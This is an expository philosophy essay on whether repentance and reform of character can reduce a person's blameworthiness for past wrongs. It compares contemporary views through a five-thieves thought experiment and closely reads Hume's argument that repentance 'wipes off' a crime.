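# Repentance and reform of character as conditions for moral responsibility

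## When a wrongdoer has changed: the question and its terms

Theories of moral responsibility are attempts to explain when people merit praise or blame for what they do, and most deal with the moment of action. On a typical theory, a person merits blame for a wrong if he did it knowingly, had control over what he was doing, and acted out of ill will or indifference. Philosophers have given much less attention to whether he still merits that blame ten or forty years later. Carlsson suggests in *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time* that this is because most of them have assumed he does.

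Outside philosophy people are less sure. Ramsoomair, in *Answering for the past*, starts from the common thought that a large enough change in what someone values could undermine his responsibility for old wrongs. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, mention the old man living quietly in Canada who turns out to have been a Nazi guard, and the friend with past betrayals who says that she has turned over a new leaf. Many people feel pulled both ways by such cases. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that repentance wipes off a crime, because the crime then no longer proves anything bad in the person's mind. Over the past fifteen years or so, a small group of philosophers has returned to the question.

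### Five thieves

Suppose five young men work in different shops, and each steals £2,000 from his employer. They know that stealing is wrong, nobody forces them, and none is in need. Each owner works out who did it and lets the matter drop without going to the police. Ten years later, none of the five has stolen again, each for a different reason.

- The watched thief works under cameras and knows it. He would empty the till on the day they broke.
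- The injured thief lost the use of his hands in an accident soon after the theft. He would still take the money if he could.
- The waiting thief wants the keys to the safe. Ten honest years are the price of his employer's trust, and he is willing to pay it.
- The reformed thief no longer wants what belongs to other people. An open till means nothing to him.
- The tempted thief is sorry for what he did and has resolved never to do it again. He still feels the pull of every open till he passes.

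Someone who had only the record of those ten years could not tell the five apart. Suppose also that none of them has apologised or paid anything back, so that their outward conduct stays the same while its causes differ. This is a little artificial for the tempted thief, since guilt, as Carlsson notes, tends to push people to express it and to repair the damage.

*Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (Matheson 2024) also uses the example of a thief, but this thief has apologised, paid compensation, felt guilty, changed her character until theft is no longer an option for her, and won her victim's forgiveness. If she is less to blame than she was, it is hard to say which of these things made the difference. The cases of the five thieves separate some of them.

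Theft is also a relatively minor wrong, so conclusions about the thieves may not apply to a murderer. Many philosophers think that nothing could end a person's blameworthiness for an atrocity, and Matheson limits his own claim to minor wrongs.

### Blame, fittingness and excuse

To blame someone, in the sense at issue here, is to hold something against him. Clarke argues in *Still Guilty* that an attitude is enough. A shop owner who has silently resented a theft for ten years blames the thief, even if she never says a word to him. The attitude can be resentment in the victim, indignation in an onlooker or guilt in the wrongdoer himself. It can also be calm, as Clarke says it often is when people blame historical figures. But blaming someone takes more than believing that he did wrong and merited blame for it. An owner who has fully forgiven her thief can still believe this without holding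 the theft against him.

A person is *blameworthy* for an act, or *culpable* for it, when he is a fitting target of blame for that act. An attitude is *fitting* when it represents its object correctly, but a fitting attitude can still be unwise or unkind to have. Matheson gives the example of a bear with sharp claws coming towards you. Fear is fitting because the bear is dangerous, but feeling it might still be a bad idea because it could alert the bear. Similarly, an owner's resentment may represent her thief accurately but only make her sleep badly.

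An *excuse* is a fact about the time of the act which shows that the person was never blameworthy, or was less blameworthy than he seemed. If one of the young men had sincerely and reasonably believed that the £2,000 was his own unpaid wages, his ignorance would excuse him. Evidence of an excuse can turn up decades later, but the excuse must have existed when he took the money. None of the five has one, and ten years of good conduct cannot supply it. Matheson insists that ceasing to be blameworthy would not exculpate anyone, because exculpation implies that the person was never blameworthy, while a person can cease to be blameworthy only if he once was. Claiming that the reformed thief is no longer blameworthy is therefore different from pleading that he did not know whose money it was.

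### Disposition, character, repentance and reform

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act, feel or respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A thing can have a disposition for years without showing it. A glass wrapped in thick padding does not break when it falls, but it is still fragile, because it would break if dropped without the padding. The cameras affect the watched thief in roughly the same way. He is still disposed to take other people's money, but he has not been in the circumstances that would bring this out.

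The injured thief is a slightly harder case. One could say that he no longer has any tendency to steal, because without the use of his hands there is no ordinary situation in which he would do it. But the accident took away only his means of stealing. He stole from the till because he wanted the money and did not care whose it was, and the accident changed neither of those.

*Character* is the whole set of a person's lasting motives, concerns and dispositions. *Reform* (Hume's word is "reformation") is a lasting change in the motives or dispositions that produced the wrong. The rest of the person's character need not change, so the reformed thief may be as vain and short-tempered as before. The waiting thief has become patient and self-controlled. These are real changes that would be admirable in other people, but he still has his motive for stealing, and his new habits help him act on it.

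*Repentance* has three parts: recognising one's act as wrong, feeling remorse for it, and resolving not to repeat it. The tempted thief has all three, and he may also have partly reformed. He still has the old desire, but he now also has a resolve against it, and if that resolve lasts then one of his dispositions has changed. The example leaves open how the reformed thief lost his desire and whether he ever felt sorry. He might have repented first and changed as a result, or he might equally have gradually stopped wanting other people's things and hardly thought about the theft since. Repentance and reform often occur together, which makes it easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

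### Four questions about each thief

When people ask whether a wrongdoer's change of heart "makes a difference", they may have any of these in mind:

1. Was he blameworthy when he took the money?
2. Is he blameworthy for it now?
3. Should other people go on blaming him?
4. Should anyone punish him?

The five thieves are stipulated to have met every usual condition for blame, so they were blameworthy at the time. Whether they still are is contested. Matheson distinguishes *becoming* blameworthy, which requires meeting the conditions for blame when one acts, from *remaining* blameworthy, which requires still meriting that blame later. He thinks a theory of blameworthiness should explain both, not least because nearly all blame happens after the act. Khoury drew the same distinction for a general audience in an essay for The Conversation. He used the example of Red, the convicted murderer in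 *The Shawshank Redemption*, who after decades in prison hardly resembles the teenager who killed someone. The claim that Red was responsible at the time is separate from the claim that he is responsible today, as an old man.

Whether other people should go on blaming a thief depends on more than whether he is blameworthy. Khoury and Matheson treat blameworthiness as a reason to blame that other considerations can outweigh. The owner may have poor evidence, or she may have cheated her own suppliers for years and be in no position to complain. Blaming him may also do more harm than good. Clarke disagrees with them about nearly everything else, but he also holds that a person can remain worthy of blame when, all things considered, nobody should blame him any longer.

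Coleman and Sarch (2012), in *Blameworthiness and Time*, argue that the passage of time separates blameworthiness from the emotions that people ought to feel. This can happen without any change in the wrongdoer. Clarke retells their example of Megan, a ten-year-old whose ball rolls into a neighbour's flowerbed. The neighbour, Mr Anderson, berates her until she cries. Her resentment is justified that afternoon, but thirty years later it would be unreasonable for her to feel anything like the same resentment, even if Anderson never apologised. The story does not require Anderson to have become a better man, so the reasonable fading of her anger is not by itself a sign that he is less to blame.

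Punishment is a separate question again, because a blaming attitude is not a sanction. Clarke calls it plainly false that someone who is once blameworthy merits punishment forever. Carlsson gives the comparison of an offender who has served his sentence. It remains true that he committed the crime, but keeping him in prison any longer would be wrong. The thieves have served no sentence, so a court could still have some reason to punish them. Part of that reason, such as deterring other shop assistants, might have little to do with what any of them is like now. In many legal systems a limitation period might stop the court from hearing the case at all, and it would protect the waiting thief and the tempted one equally.

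Whether the reformed thief must repay the £2,000 is separate from all four questions. Khoury and Matheson allow that someone who is no longer blameworthy for a wrong may still owe compensation, for instance because he benefited from it. So the thief might have to repay the money whether or not he is still blameworthy.

### What the fixed past settles

"You can't change the past" sounds like a short answer to all of this. It is a good answer to the question whether the thieves were blameworthy. Nothing that they do now can alter what they knew and wanted when they opened the till, and both sides of the debate agree on that. The difficulty is that two different claims sound alike:

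- It will always be true that [the thief was blameworthy when he stole].
- It is true that [the thief was blameworthy when he stole, and has been ever since, and always will be].

The two claims differ only in their brackets. Khoury and Matheson call the first trivial because it follows from the fixity of the past. The second does not follow. They give the example of a fast swimmer. If a woman swims fast at twenty, it will always be true that she was fast at twenty, but she may be slow at eighty. They suspect that some philosophers have moved from the trivial claim to the substantial one without noticing, and they read a 1988 passage by Michael Zimmerman this way.

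This removes a bad argument, but it does not show that the thieves have stopped being blameworthy, or even that they could. Some facts about people are permanent, and Matheson's own example is where a person was born. The dispute is over whether being blameworthy for a theft can end, like being a fast swimmer, or is permanent, like having been born in Leeds. In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, a reply to Matheson, Clarke grants the distinction between becoming and remaining blameworthy but disputes its importance. He thinks that what keeps a person blameworthy for an offence is the same thing that made him blameworthy. That may be right, but it is a claim about blame and needs its own defence.

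Although the past is fixed, it does not settle whether the owner should go on resenting the thief or whether a court should sentence him. Both decisions depend partly on things that change, such as how long she has already been angry and what a punishment would now achieve.

### The three positions

Khoury and Matheson hold that blameworthiness diminishes as the wrongdoer's character changes. More exactly, it diminishes with the loss of *psychological connectedness*, the degree to which the earlier person's particular mental states survive in the later one. Clarke holds that a person who is blameworthy for an act stays equally blameworthy for it forever, whatever he does or becomes. The third position is that remorse and amends reduce blameworthiness. In Carlsson's version, the reduction depends on whether the wrongdoer has felt the guilt he deserved to feel.

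Clarke's position is the *permanence view*, which some writers call interminability. The other two are forms of the *terminability view*, on which blameworthiness for an act can diminish, and perhaps end, after the act. Matheson points out that a single possible case in which blameworthiness diminishes even slightly would refute the permanence view, while the terminability view allows that people remain blameworthy for some wrongs forever. Fazeli (2026) defends another variant in a doctoral dissertation, *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*. He argues that blameworthiness ends when the wrongdoer receives the harm he deserves, and that it outlasts his death if he does not receive it.

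On all three positions, the watched thief, the injured thief and the waiting thief are as blameworthy as they were ten years ago. The positions disagree about the reformed thief and the tempted thief. If the reformed thief lost his desire without feeling sorry, he is less blameworthy on Khoury and Matheson's view but just as blameworthy as before on Carlsson's. The tempted thief has the remorse that matters to Carlsson, but he still has much of the desire that matters to Khoury and Matheson. On Clarke's view, neither man's blameworthiness has changed, though Clarke could agree that the owners should stop holding the thefts against them.

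## Hume's account of blame, character and repentance

The claim that repentance wipes off a crime comes from Hume's *Of liberty and necessity*, a pair of sections on free will in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume mentions repentance in a single sentence, as evidence for a larger argument that he reused with small changes in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

Hume was defending what he called the doctrine of necessity, which holds that human actions follow from motives, temper and circumstances as regularly as other events follow from their causes. By "necessity" he meant only that like causes regularly go with like effects, and that people infer one from the other. In his example, a condemned prisoner foresees his death as certainly from the constancy of his guards as from the working of the axe. The opposing doctrine is "liberty", which in these sections means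 that actions have no such causes. Hume thought this was just another name for chance.

Hume argued that blame depends on necessity, because nobody can merit blame for an action unless it came from a cause in him. He was answering the common objection that necessity would destroy morality, since nobody could merit blame for what he was bound to do.

### The argument of the Treatise

The argument takes up two paragraphs, 2.3.2.6 and 2.3.2.7 in the standard numbering. Hume did not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

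1. People feel hatred and anger towards persons, or towards other creatures with thought and consciousness. An action provokes these passions only through its connection with whoever did it.
2. Actions are "temporary and perishing". Once the theft is over, there is no theft left to be angry with.
3. So an action can count against a person only if it came from something durable in his character.
4. An action that did come from such a cause is proof of it, and the action makes the person criminal "merely" as proof of it.
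5. If the cause later alters, the action stops being a just proof.
6. So the action stops making him criminal.

"Criminal" has nothing to do with the law here. It is close to "blameworthy", and a spiteful remark could be criminal in this sense.

The first three steps come from the earlier paragraph, where Hume uses them to argue against the doctrine of liberty. Suppose a theft came from nothing lasting in the thief. A moment later, nothing would connect him with it, and he would be "as pure and untainted" as on the day he was born. Hume thinks this is absurd. He allows that such an action could still be contrary to all the rules of morality, but he denies that the person would be responsible for it.

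Step 4 is a much stronger claim than step 3. Someone could accept that blame requires a bad and lasting cause and still think that a thief who once had such a cause deserves blame forever. The word "merely" in step 4 rules this out. If an action counts against a person only as evidence, it no longer counts against them once it stops being evidence. Without step 4, nothing would follow about repentance. Whether Hume is entitled to step 4 is a separate question.

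Hume also drew something like the distinction between ceasing to be blameworthy and never having been so. He wrote that when the principles in a person's mind alter, the actions that came from them "cease to be criminal", whereas on the doctrine of liberty they "never were criminal". The reformed thief's act was a just proof of greed on the day he committed it, so he has no excuse. Saying that the *action* ceases to be criminal is a little odd, since it ended ten years ago and cannot change. Presumably Hume meant that it ceases to make the thief criminal, which is how he put the point earlier in the same sentence.

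### Ignorance, haste and repentance

To support step 4, Hume pointed to three judgments that he thought people make every day, whatever they say about free will:

- They do not blame people for evil actions done "ignorantly and casually", because the causes of such actions are momentary and end with them.
- They blame people less for hasty actions than for deliberate ones. A hasty temper is a lasting cause, but it "operates only by intervals, and infects not the whole character".
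- They think that repentance wipes off every crime.

Suppose a sixth shop worker carries home a bag with £2,000 in it, thinking it holds his lunch. An honest person who made the same mistake would have done the same, so the act is no evidence of anything bad in the worker. Hume similarly writes in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens Book III of the *Treatise*, that a person who makes a mistake of fact is more to be lamented than blamed, and that nobody regards such errors as a defect in his moral character.

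A seventh worker argues with the owner, grabs a handful of notes from the till and storms out. He will have the same temper next week, so his act is evidence of a lasting trait, but it is weak evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day. The five thieves were not provoked and knew whose money it was, so their thefts were good evidence of how little they cared about other people's property.

In all of these cases, how far a person is to blame for an act depends on how much bad and lasting character the act is evidence of. What the man with the lunch bag did is evidence of none, and storming out is evidence of a limited fault. A deliberate theft is evidence of a good deal of bad character, until the thief changes.

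This principle treats facts about the time of the act and facts about later years in the same way. Ignorance excuses because there was never a bad quality for the act to prove, and later repentance removes blame because the quality has gone. Matheson wants a theory of blameworthiness to explain both how people become blameworthy and how they remain so. Hume's principle does both, which is probably its most attractive feature.

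Hume's argument is what philosophers now call an inference to the best explanation. He asks how to account for the power of repentance "but by asserting" his principle, where "but" means "except". He does not consider rival explanations, such as that the man with the lunch bag meant no harm. He also gives no example of a crime that repentance has wiped off. This omission matters because he reports it as common opinion that repentance wipes off "every crime", and many people would refuse to extend that to atrocities. However, some of his opponents were religious, and he may have expected them to grant the power of repentance without argument.

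### The change of wording in the Enquiry

In the Treatise, Hume wrote that repentance clears a person of any crime, "especially if attended with an evident reformation of life and manners". In the Enquiry, he dropped "especially" and "evident", writing that repentance wipes off every crime "if attended with a reformation of life and manners".

The word "especially" in the Treatise suggests that repentance is enough by itself, and that reform makes the result more complete or more certain. The Enquiry omits the word, which makes reform look like a condition. The Enquiry sentence literally means only that repentance together with reform is enough, but a parent who tells a child that she can have pudding if she finishes her peas is normally understood to mean that she can't have it otherwise. Suppose a thief feels real remorse and resolves never to steal again, but steals again within a month.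 On the Treatise wording, his repentance could have cleared him until he stole again, but on the Enquiry wording it did not.

The explanation after this sentence is nearly the same in both books, and it fits the Enquiry wording better. According to this explanation, the person stops being criminal because the principles that produced the act have changed, so remorse without this change is not enough.

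"Especially" in the Treatise can also be read as referring to how sure observers can be that a person's principles have altered, which would make the Treatise consistent with the Enquiry. Remorse is some sign of such a change, and years of changed conduct are a better one. "Evident" fits this reading, since a reform that nobody could detect would not make anyone surer. This seems the most charitable reading of the Treatise, but it is hard to know whether Hume had it in mind. He does not explain the changes in wording in the Enquiry paragraph, and he may only have been tightening his prose.

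More surprisingly, Hume does not mention repentance in either version of the explanation. In the Treatise, he says that actions cease to be just proofs "by any alteration of these principles", which would include a man's greed gradually wearing off as he got older, whether or not he ever felt sorry. Repentance can still matter as a cause, a sign or a part of the change, but if the explanation is right, it cannot clear anyone without that change.

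The phrase "life and manners" raises a similar problem, because "manners" here means something like habits of conduct, which a person can change while keeping the motive that once made him steal. Hume mentions remorse and outward conduct in the sentence about repentance, but only the principles behind them in his explanation. Where the two conflict, the explanation is the better guide to his considered view, because he argues from it.

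Hume made one other change that affects the argument. In the Treatise, he calls a person the "constant and universal object" of hatred or anger, which describes whom people in fact hate. In the Enquiry, he calls a person the "only proper object" of hatred or vengeance. "Proper" is close to "fitting", so it suggests that some hatred is not fitting.

### Blame as a calm kind of hatred

Step 3, the claim that an action counts against someone only through something lasting in him, needs more support than Hume gives it in the sections on free will. His reasons for it come from his theory of the passions, which he set out in Book II of the Treatise and applied to morals in Book III.

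Hume held that reason alone cannot distinguish virtue from vice, and that people feel the difference. A generous character is pleasant to contemplate and a treacherous one is unpleasant. Approval and blame arise from this pleasure and pain, and Hume calls them "nothing but a fainter and more imperceptible love or hatred".

Hume classed love and hatred, along with pride and humility, as indirect passions, which have both a cause and an object. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he explains that the object of pride is oneself, while its cause is some accomplishment or possession. The object of love or hatred is another person. The cause can produce the passion only if it is pleasant or unpleasant in its own right and is related to the person who is the passion's object.

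A handsome house pleases people who walk past. Its owner is proud of it, and a visitor may think better of the owner for it. If nobody owned the house, it would still please people, but it wouldn't make them think well of anyone. Blame works the same way. A thief's dishonesty is unpleasant to contemplate and belongs to him, so people who think about it feel a mild hatred towards him. A flood that washed the money out of a till would also be unpleasant, but people wouldn't hate anyone for it, because it isn't part of anyone's character.

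Hume adds that the feeling counts as moral only when people consider a character "in general", apart from their own interests. The shop owner's fury about her £2,000 is not yet moral blame, though she may find the two hard to separate. She can also blame the thief without being furious. In *Hume on Responsibility and Punishment*, Russell (1990) takes the moral sentiments to be calm forms of love and hatred. For Hume, a calm passion causes little disturbance in the mind but can still be strong enough to direct what a person does.

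The requirement that the cause should last first appears in Hume's discussion of pride. "What is casual and inconstant gives but little joy, and less pride," he wrote, because its connection with the person is so short. Someone who borrows a splendid coat for an evening may enjoy wearing it but will hardly be proud of it for long. In Book III, Hume applied the same idea to morals. He held that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of "durable principles of the mind", and that actions that come from no constant principle "have no influence on love or hatred". This is much stricter than the remark about pride, which would suggest only that people blame others *less* for a passing quality. Hume called the stricter claim self-evident.

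Nobody can observe another person's motives directly, so people infer them from actions, which Hume calls "external signs". They blame a father who neglects his child, for instance, because the neglect is a sign that he lacks natural affection. But they revise their judgment when they find that they have misread a sign. If they discovered that he had loved the child all along and that some unknown circumstance had prevented him from caring for her, they would withdraw the blame and think as well of him as if he had done so.

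The theory also implies that the ten years since the thefts make no difference by themselves. Hume accepts that feelings fade with distance, but he thinks that people correct for this in their considered judgments. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, and nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. In the same way, people blame a bad action in a history book as much as one that a neighbour did the other day. So Hume could agree with Coleman and Sarch that a victim's resentment may reasonably fade, and still hold that the wrongdoer is as blameworthy as ever. He needs a change in the wrongdoer. (The wicked of the history books have no character left to change, and it is not obvious what he should say about them.)

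### Two ways of reading the argument

How much Hume's sentence about repentance proves depends on the kind of argument it belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hume on Free Will* distinguishes a "classical" interpretation of Hume from a "naturalistic" one.

On the classical interpretation, Hume is one of the classical compatibilists, a line of philosophers from Thomas Hobbes to Moritz Schlick who think that people can be free and responsible even if every action has prior causes. A person acts freely when his own desires cause what he does, and unfreely when something outside him compels him. On this interpretation, Hume's argument is about the logic of our concepts. An uncaused action would be random, so it could not belong to anyone, and nobody could be responsible for it. Those who read Hume this way also tend to credit him with a forward-looking account of responsibility,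 in which rewards and punishments are meant to influence what people do.

Hume's sentence about repentance is awkward for classical readers. Whether the thief acted freely depends on how things were when he opened the till, and later remorse cannot change that. A classical reader could say that blaming a repentant man is now pointless because he no longer needs blame to keep him honest, but this only gives other people a reason to stop blaming him. Hume concluded that the action itself was no longer criminal, and he did not base this on the usefulness of blame.

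Paul Russell has developed the naturalistic interpretation in most detail. He argues that Hume was describing when people are *felt* to be responsible. To hold someone responsible is to have a moral sentiment towards him, and such sentiments arise only when people can infer his character from what he did. If they thought that nothing in him caused the action, they could not make this inference and would be psychologically unable to blame him. This is a different claim from saying that blaming him would be unreasonable.

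In a later book chapter, *Responsibility Naturalized*, Russell (2002) contrasts Hume's method with a "rationalistic" one, whose maxim is "think, then look". A rationalistic philosopher first works out what the concept of responsibility requires, then checks whether any human being meets the requirements. Hume starts from the attitudes and practices that people already have, and he can still criticise them from within.

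On this reading, the repentance sentence is a psychological claim. For example, a woman hears that a man has robbed his employer, infers that he is greedy and disapproves of him. When she later learns that he has changed, she no longer finds anything in him unpleasant to contemplate, so her disapproval stops. Russell notes that, for Hume, expectations about how a person's character tends to operate shape the moral sentiments, and that people base those expectations on the person's past conduct. This reading also gives the word "evident" a purpose, because a reform that nobody noticed would not change anyone's feelings.

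This reading seems to fit better, because Hume presents the power of repentance as a fact about how people judge and then asks what explains it. He makes a similar point in the Enquiry with the example of a man robbed of a considerable sum, who is no less vexed when philosophers assure him that everything is for the best overall. Blame arises from how characters and actions appear to people, and no speculative theory can remove it, though news about the robber's character might.

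We cannot tell from psychology alone whether people are *right* to stop blaming. A hypocrite would be cleared as soon as he had fooled everyone. Russell answers this only in a footnote. Hume allows that a moral sentiment can be indirectly unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. If blame rests on the belief that a person has some bad quality, it is a mistake to blame him once he no longer has it, and it is also a mistake to approve of a hypocrite. This comes close to saying that blame is fitting only while the bad quality lasts. But it leaves out the owner who knows that her thief has changed and still blames him. People like her are not rare, and they have no false belief to correct.

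### Punishing the reformed

Hume wrote that a person cannot become "the object of punishment or vengeance" for an action that came from nothing durable in him. This raises the question of how Hume would treat a criminal whose principles have changed.

Hume's remarks on punishment are brief and scattered, and some sound as if he cared only about its benefits to society. Russell finds Hume's clearest statement on the subject in "Of the Immortality of the Soul", a posthumous essay in which Hume attacks the idea of eternal punishment. Hume argues that punishment without any purpose is inconsistent with our ideas of goodness and justice, and that punishment should bear some proportion to the offence. Punishing the dead would serve no purpose for human society, and punishing them forever would be out of all proportion to what "so frail a creature as man" can do.

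From this and the other passages, Russell reconstructs a theory that separates the question of why society should punish at all from the question of who may be punished and how severely. Society should punish because doing so deters people from crime and reforms those who commit it. But it may punish only those whom people justly blame, and no more severely than the blame warrants, so it would be unjust to punish an innocent man even if everyone else were safer for it. Adam Smith, Hume's friend, thought that justified resentment was enough to justify punishment. Hume thought that it only made a person liable to punishment, and that the punishment also had to benefit society.

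If altered principles end a person's blameworthiness, this theory gives reformed people quite strong protection from punishment. Nobody can justly blame the reformed thief any longer, so nobody can justly punish him, even if a well-publicised sentence would deter a hundred other shop assistants from stealing. A thief who has half reformed would be liable to a lighter punishment than before. A court that followed this rule would also have to free a murderer as soon as it was certain he had reformed, whatever effect his release had on other people. Hume does not draw this conclusion in the passages on punishment that Russell discusses, and many of his readers would have resisted it.

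### Hume's verdict on the five thieves

A thief who stops stealing only because cameras are watching him is still to blame. Hume remarks that reward and punishment can change people's moral qualities, "or at least the actions, that proceed from them". The cameras have changed only the thief's actions, and he is as indifferent to other people's property as before.

Hume discusses the reverse of the injured thief's case at some length. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," he wrote. People admire a benevolent man shut up in a dungeon, where he cannot help anybody, because they separate his disposition from his luck. They also admire a well-designed house even if they know that nobody will ever live in it. By the same reasoning, bad luck should not cancel a bad disposition. The injured thief still has the character of a man who steals and lacks only the use of his hands.

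The waiting thief poses a problem for the phrase "reformation of life and manners". His outward reform is the most impressive of the five. He is punctual, patient and strictly honest with money, and after ten years his employer may think very highly of him. But the greed behind his theft remains, and it is the reason for his good behaviour. By Hume's explanation, the theft is still as just a proof of that greed as it ever was. Hume warns that people tend to fix their attention on the signs and neglect the thing signified. An employer who admires this man has made that mistake, and her good opinion of him rests on a false belief.

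Things are almost the other way round with the reformed thief. If he has never felt sorry, then the sentence about repentance does not cover him in either version. The explanation does. His theft was evidence that he wanted other people's money and did not mind taking it, and neither is true of him any more. Hume's principle therefore clears him, and it would do so even if the change had simply happened to him. (Hume thought that people have little power to change their own characters in any case.)

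The remaining case is the tempted thief, who has repented and has not stolen for ten years, so he meets the conditions in both the Treatise and the Enquiry. But he is still tempted by every open till. In the Treatise, Hume counts actions as proofs of criminal "passions or principles", and the thief still has one of the passions behind the theft. In the Enquiry, Hume mentions only "criminal principles", which would help the thief's case, but in the next paragraph he includes passions and affections among the things that actions indicate. The change of wording is therefore too slight to settle the case.

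Hume's psychology is more helpful. He says that a passion becomes a "settled principle of action" when it is the predominant inclination of the soul, and that strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. Ten years ago, the desire for money was predominant in this man. Now his resolve is predominant, even though the desire is more violent. So he acts on a different principle, though his desire for money hasn't changed.

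The tempted thief is a little like a man Hume describes who has no gratitude, hates himself for lacking it, and does grateful things from a sense of duty, partly in the hope of acquiring the feeling by practice. The thief's honesty may seem poor because it takes so much effort, but Hume treats property as a special case. When he asks why he should repay a loan, he answers that a regard for justice and an abhorrence of knavery are reason enough for anyone with "the least grain of honesty", at least in a civilised society. The tempted thief now has that regard, and it stops him from stealing. On the whole, then, he should be much less to blame than he was, though not as free of blame as a man who isn't tempted. Hume doesn't explain how to work out how much blame is left.

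## Whether Hume's argument reaches its conclusion

Hume's claim about repentance depends on his premise that an act makes a person criminal only as proof of something bad in his mind. He inferred this premise from a few everyday judgments, so it should fit others too. There are difficulties with whether it does, and with whether his conclusion follows from it.

### What an old theft proves

Suppose an X-ray from 2016 shows a broken arm that has since healed. The X-ray is still good proof that the arm was broken in 2016, but a doctor cannot use it to determine whether the arm is broken today.

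A theft is evidence in the same way, and it could be evidence for either of two claims:

- The thief *was* greedy when he stole.
- The thief *is* greedy now.

A thief's reform changes only what his theft proves about him now. Hume wrote that when a person's principles alter, his actions "cease to be just proofs", but they still prove what he used to be like. To conclude that they also cease to be criminal, Hume needs the further premise that a person is to blame now only for bad qualities he has now.

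With this premise added, the conclusion follows, but the premise is very close to the conclusion. Anyone who thinks the reformed thief is still to blame for what he was like ten years ago will reject the premise, so Hume needs an independent reason for it.

Hume also can't mean that blame varies with the strength of the evidence. A ten-year-old theft is rather weak evidence of what anyone is like today, including the watched thief, who hasn't changed at all. If blame depended on the strength of the evidence, all five thieves would become less blameworthy simply because their thefts were getting old. For Hume, blame must depend on whether the bad quality is still there.

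### Blaming the greed or blaming the theft

Whether the extra premise is plausible depends partly on what people are blaming when they blame a thief.

People who blame a thief might be blaming him for his greed, which the theft merely revealed. The premise is then natural, since it would be odd to keep blaming someone for greed he no longer has. But the question was whether he is still blameworthy for the theft, and on this view he never was. He was blameworthy for being greedy, as was any equally greedy man who never had a chance to steal. Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, reports an objection of this kind from George Sher, who thinks that even bad people are to blame for their bad acts and not, or not only, for their bad characters.

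Alternatively, people might be blaming him for the theft itself, which might count against him because it came from his greed. Some of Hume's language suggests this, as when he wrote that actions with no cause in a person's character "infix not themselves upon him", as if greed were what attaches the theft to the thief. But the theft came from the man's greed ten years ago, and his later reform doesn't change that.

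Hume's conclusion follows fairly easily if people blame the greed, but then it isn't about the theft, which is what it needs to be about. If people blame the theft itself, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Kauppinen combines the two by saying that blame "targets a person's character, as manifested by bad thoughts, words, and actions". This requires both a bad quality and some conduct that shows it, so the greedy man who never had a chance to steal is not to blame. It is probably the best short statement of what Hume was trying to say. However, it doesn't settle *when* the person must have the bad character, and the argument about repentance depends on that.

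### What the theory of the passions supplies

Hume comes closest to defending the extra premise earlier in Book II of the Treatise, where he explains why people hate someone who hurts them on purpose more than someone who hurts them by accident. An action is soon over, and merely causing it links a person to it too weakly to make anyone hate him. But Hume thinks an intention reveals qualities that remain in the person after the action. These qualities connect him with the action, so people who think of him also think of the qualities, unless "repentance and a change of life" have altered them. In that case, he says, "the passion is likewise alter'd".

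This does give the present a special role. The theft is over, and what connects the thief to it is something still in him. When that disappears, the connection seems to disappear too.

However, Hume is describing how one idea leads to another in an observer's mind, and the idea of a past quality can do this as well as the idea of a present one. When the shop owner thinks of her former employee, she may think first of how little it once bothered him to rob her, even if she knows that he has changed. Hume's theory of the mind allows for this. He held that a mind is just a succession of "perceptions", his word for thoughts, feelings and sensations of every kind, so the thief's old greed belongs to the same succession as his present honesty. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, suggests that observers can love a repentant wrongdoer when they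 consider her mind since she repented, and can presumably also disapprove of her mind in the years before.

Blaming the dead is another difficulty for Hume's argument. He lists "the cruelty of Nero" among the facts that people learn from written records, and Kauppinen notes that Hume thinks it can be appropriate to blame people who have died. But Nero has no qualities now. Hume could say that people should judge the dead as they last were, which sounds reasonable. But if a dead man's past qualities can count against him, it is not obvious why a living man's past qualities can't.

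Kauppinen supports the premise better by distinguishing two kinds of blame. *Reactive* blame consists of attitudes such as resentment, indignation and guilt. *Relational* blame, an idea he takes from T. M. Scanlon, means changing one's relationship with a person because of what his conduct reveals about him, for instance by withdrawing trust or good will. Someone who sees a friend being rude to a waiter may stop inviting him to dinner, even without resenting him. Kauppinen thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that he is describing relational blame. Hume said that love, in his broad sense, shows itself in friendship, esteem and good will, so the opposite attitude presumably involves withholding them.

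The premise makes sense for relational blame. Whether the owner should trust the thief with the keys to the safe depends on what he is like now, so if she knows that he has become honest, she is mistaken to keep distrusting him. Kauppinen also thinks that blame had a forward-looking purpose for Hume, because expressing it can improve people's dispositions. (Some readers, such as Philippa Foot, took this to be Hume's whole view.) Blaming a thief who has already reformed no longer serves that purpose either.

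Resentment seems to work differently. The owner could give the reformed thief his job back, leave him alone with the till and still resent what he did to her, because her resentment is about how he regarded her when he took the money. Kauppinen grants that defenders of reactive blame need to explain why people may target someone for a state of mind that he has quite possibly lost. One answer, from Pamela Hieronymi, is that a past wrong for which nobody has apologised or atoned still stands as a claim that such treatment of the victim is acceptable, and reform in private would not withdraw that claim.

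Philosophers still disagree about what blaming someone implies about them. But Hume's theory seems to give the owner a good reason to trust the reformed thief again, and little reason to think that her resentment no longer fits him.

### A kind person's one cruel act

Suppose a nurse has been kind to her patients for thirty years. One night a patient annoys her, and out of spite she moves his call bell out of reach and leaves him in pain until morning. She knows what she is doing, and she never does anything like it again. Most people would say she is to blame. But if an act counts against a person only when it comes from something durable in her character, it is hard to see how this act could count against the nurse.

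Hume knew that people sometimes act out of character. He imagined an opponent of determinism asking what creature "departs more widely" from its character and disposition than man. Hume replied that actions that look irregular have causes that observers have missed. In the Enquiry he gave the example of an obliging person who gives a peevish answer because he has a toothache or hasn't had his dinner.

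This is a reasonable defence of determinism, but it makes the problem about blame worse, because the toothache that caused the peevish answer is not part of the man's character. Hume writes, in arguing against the doctrine of liberty, as if an action must come either from something lasting in the person or from nothing in him at all. The peevish answer and the nurse's cruelty came from passing states of mind, so they don't fit either description.

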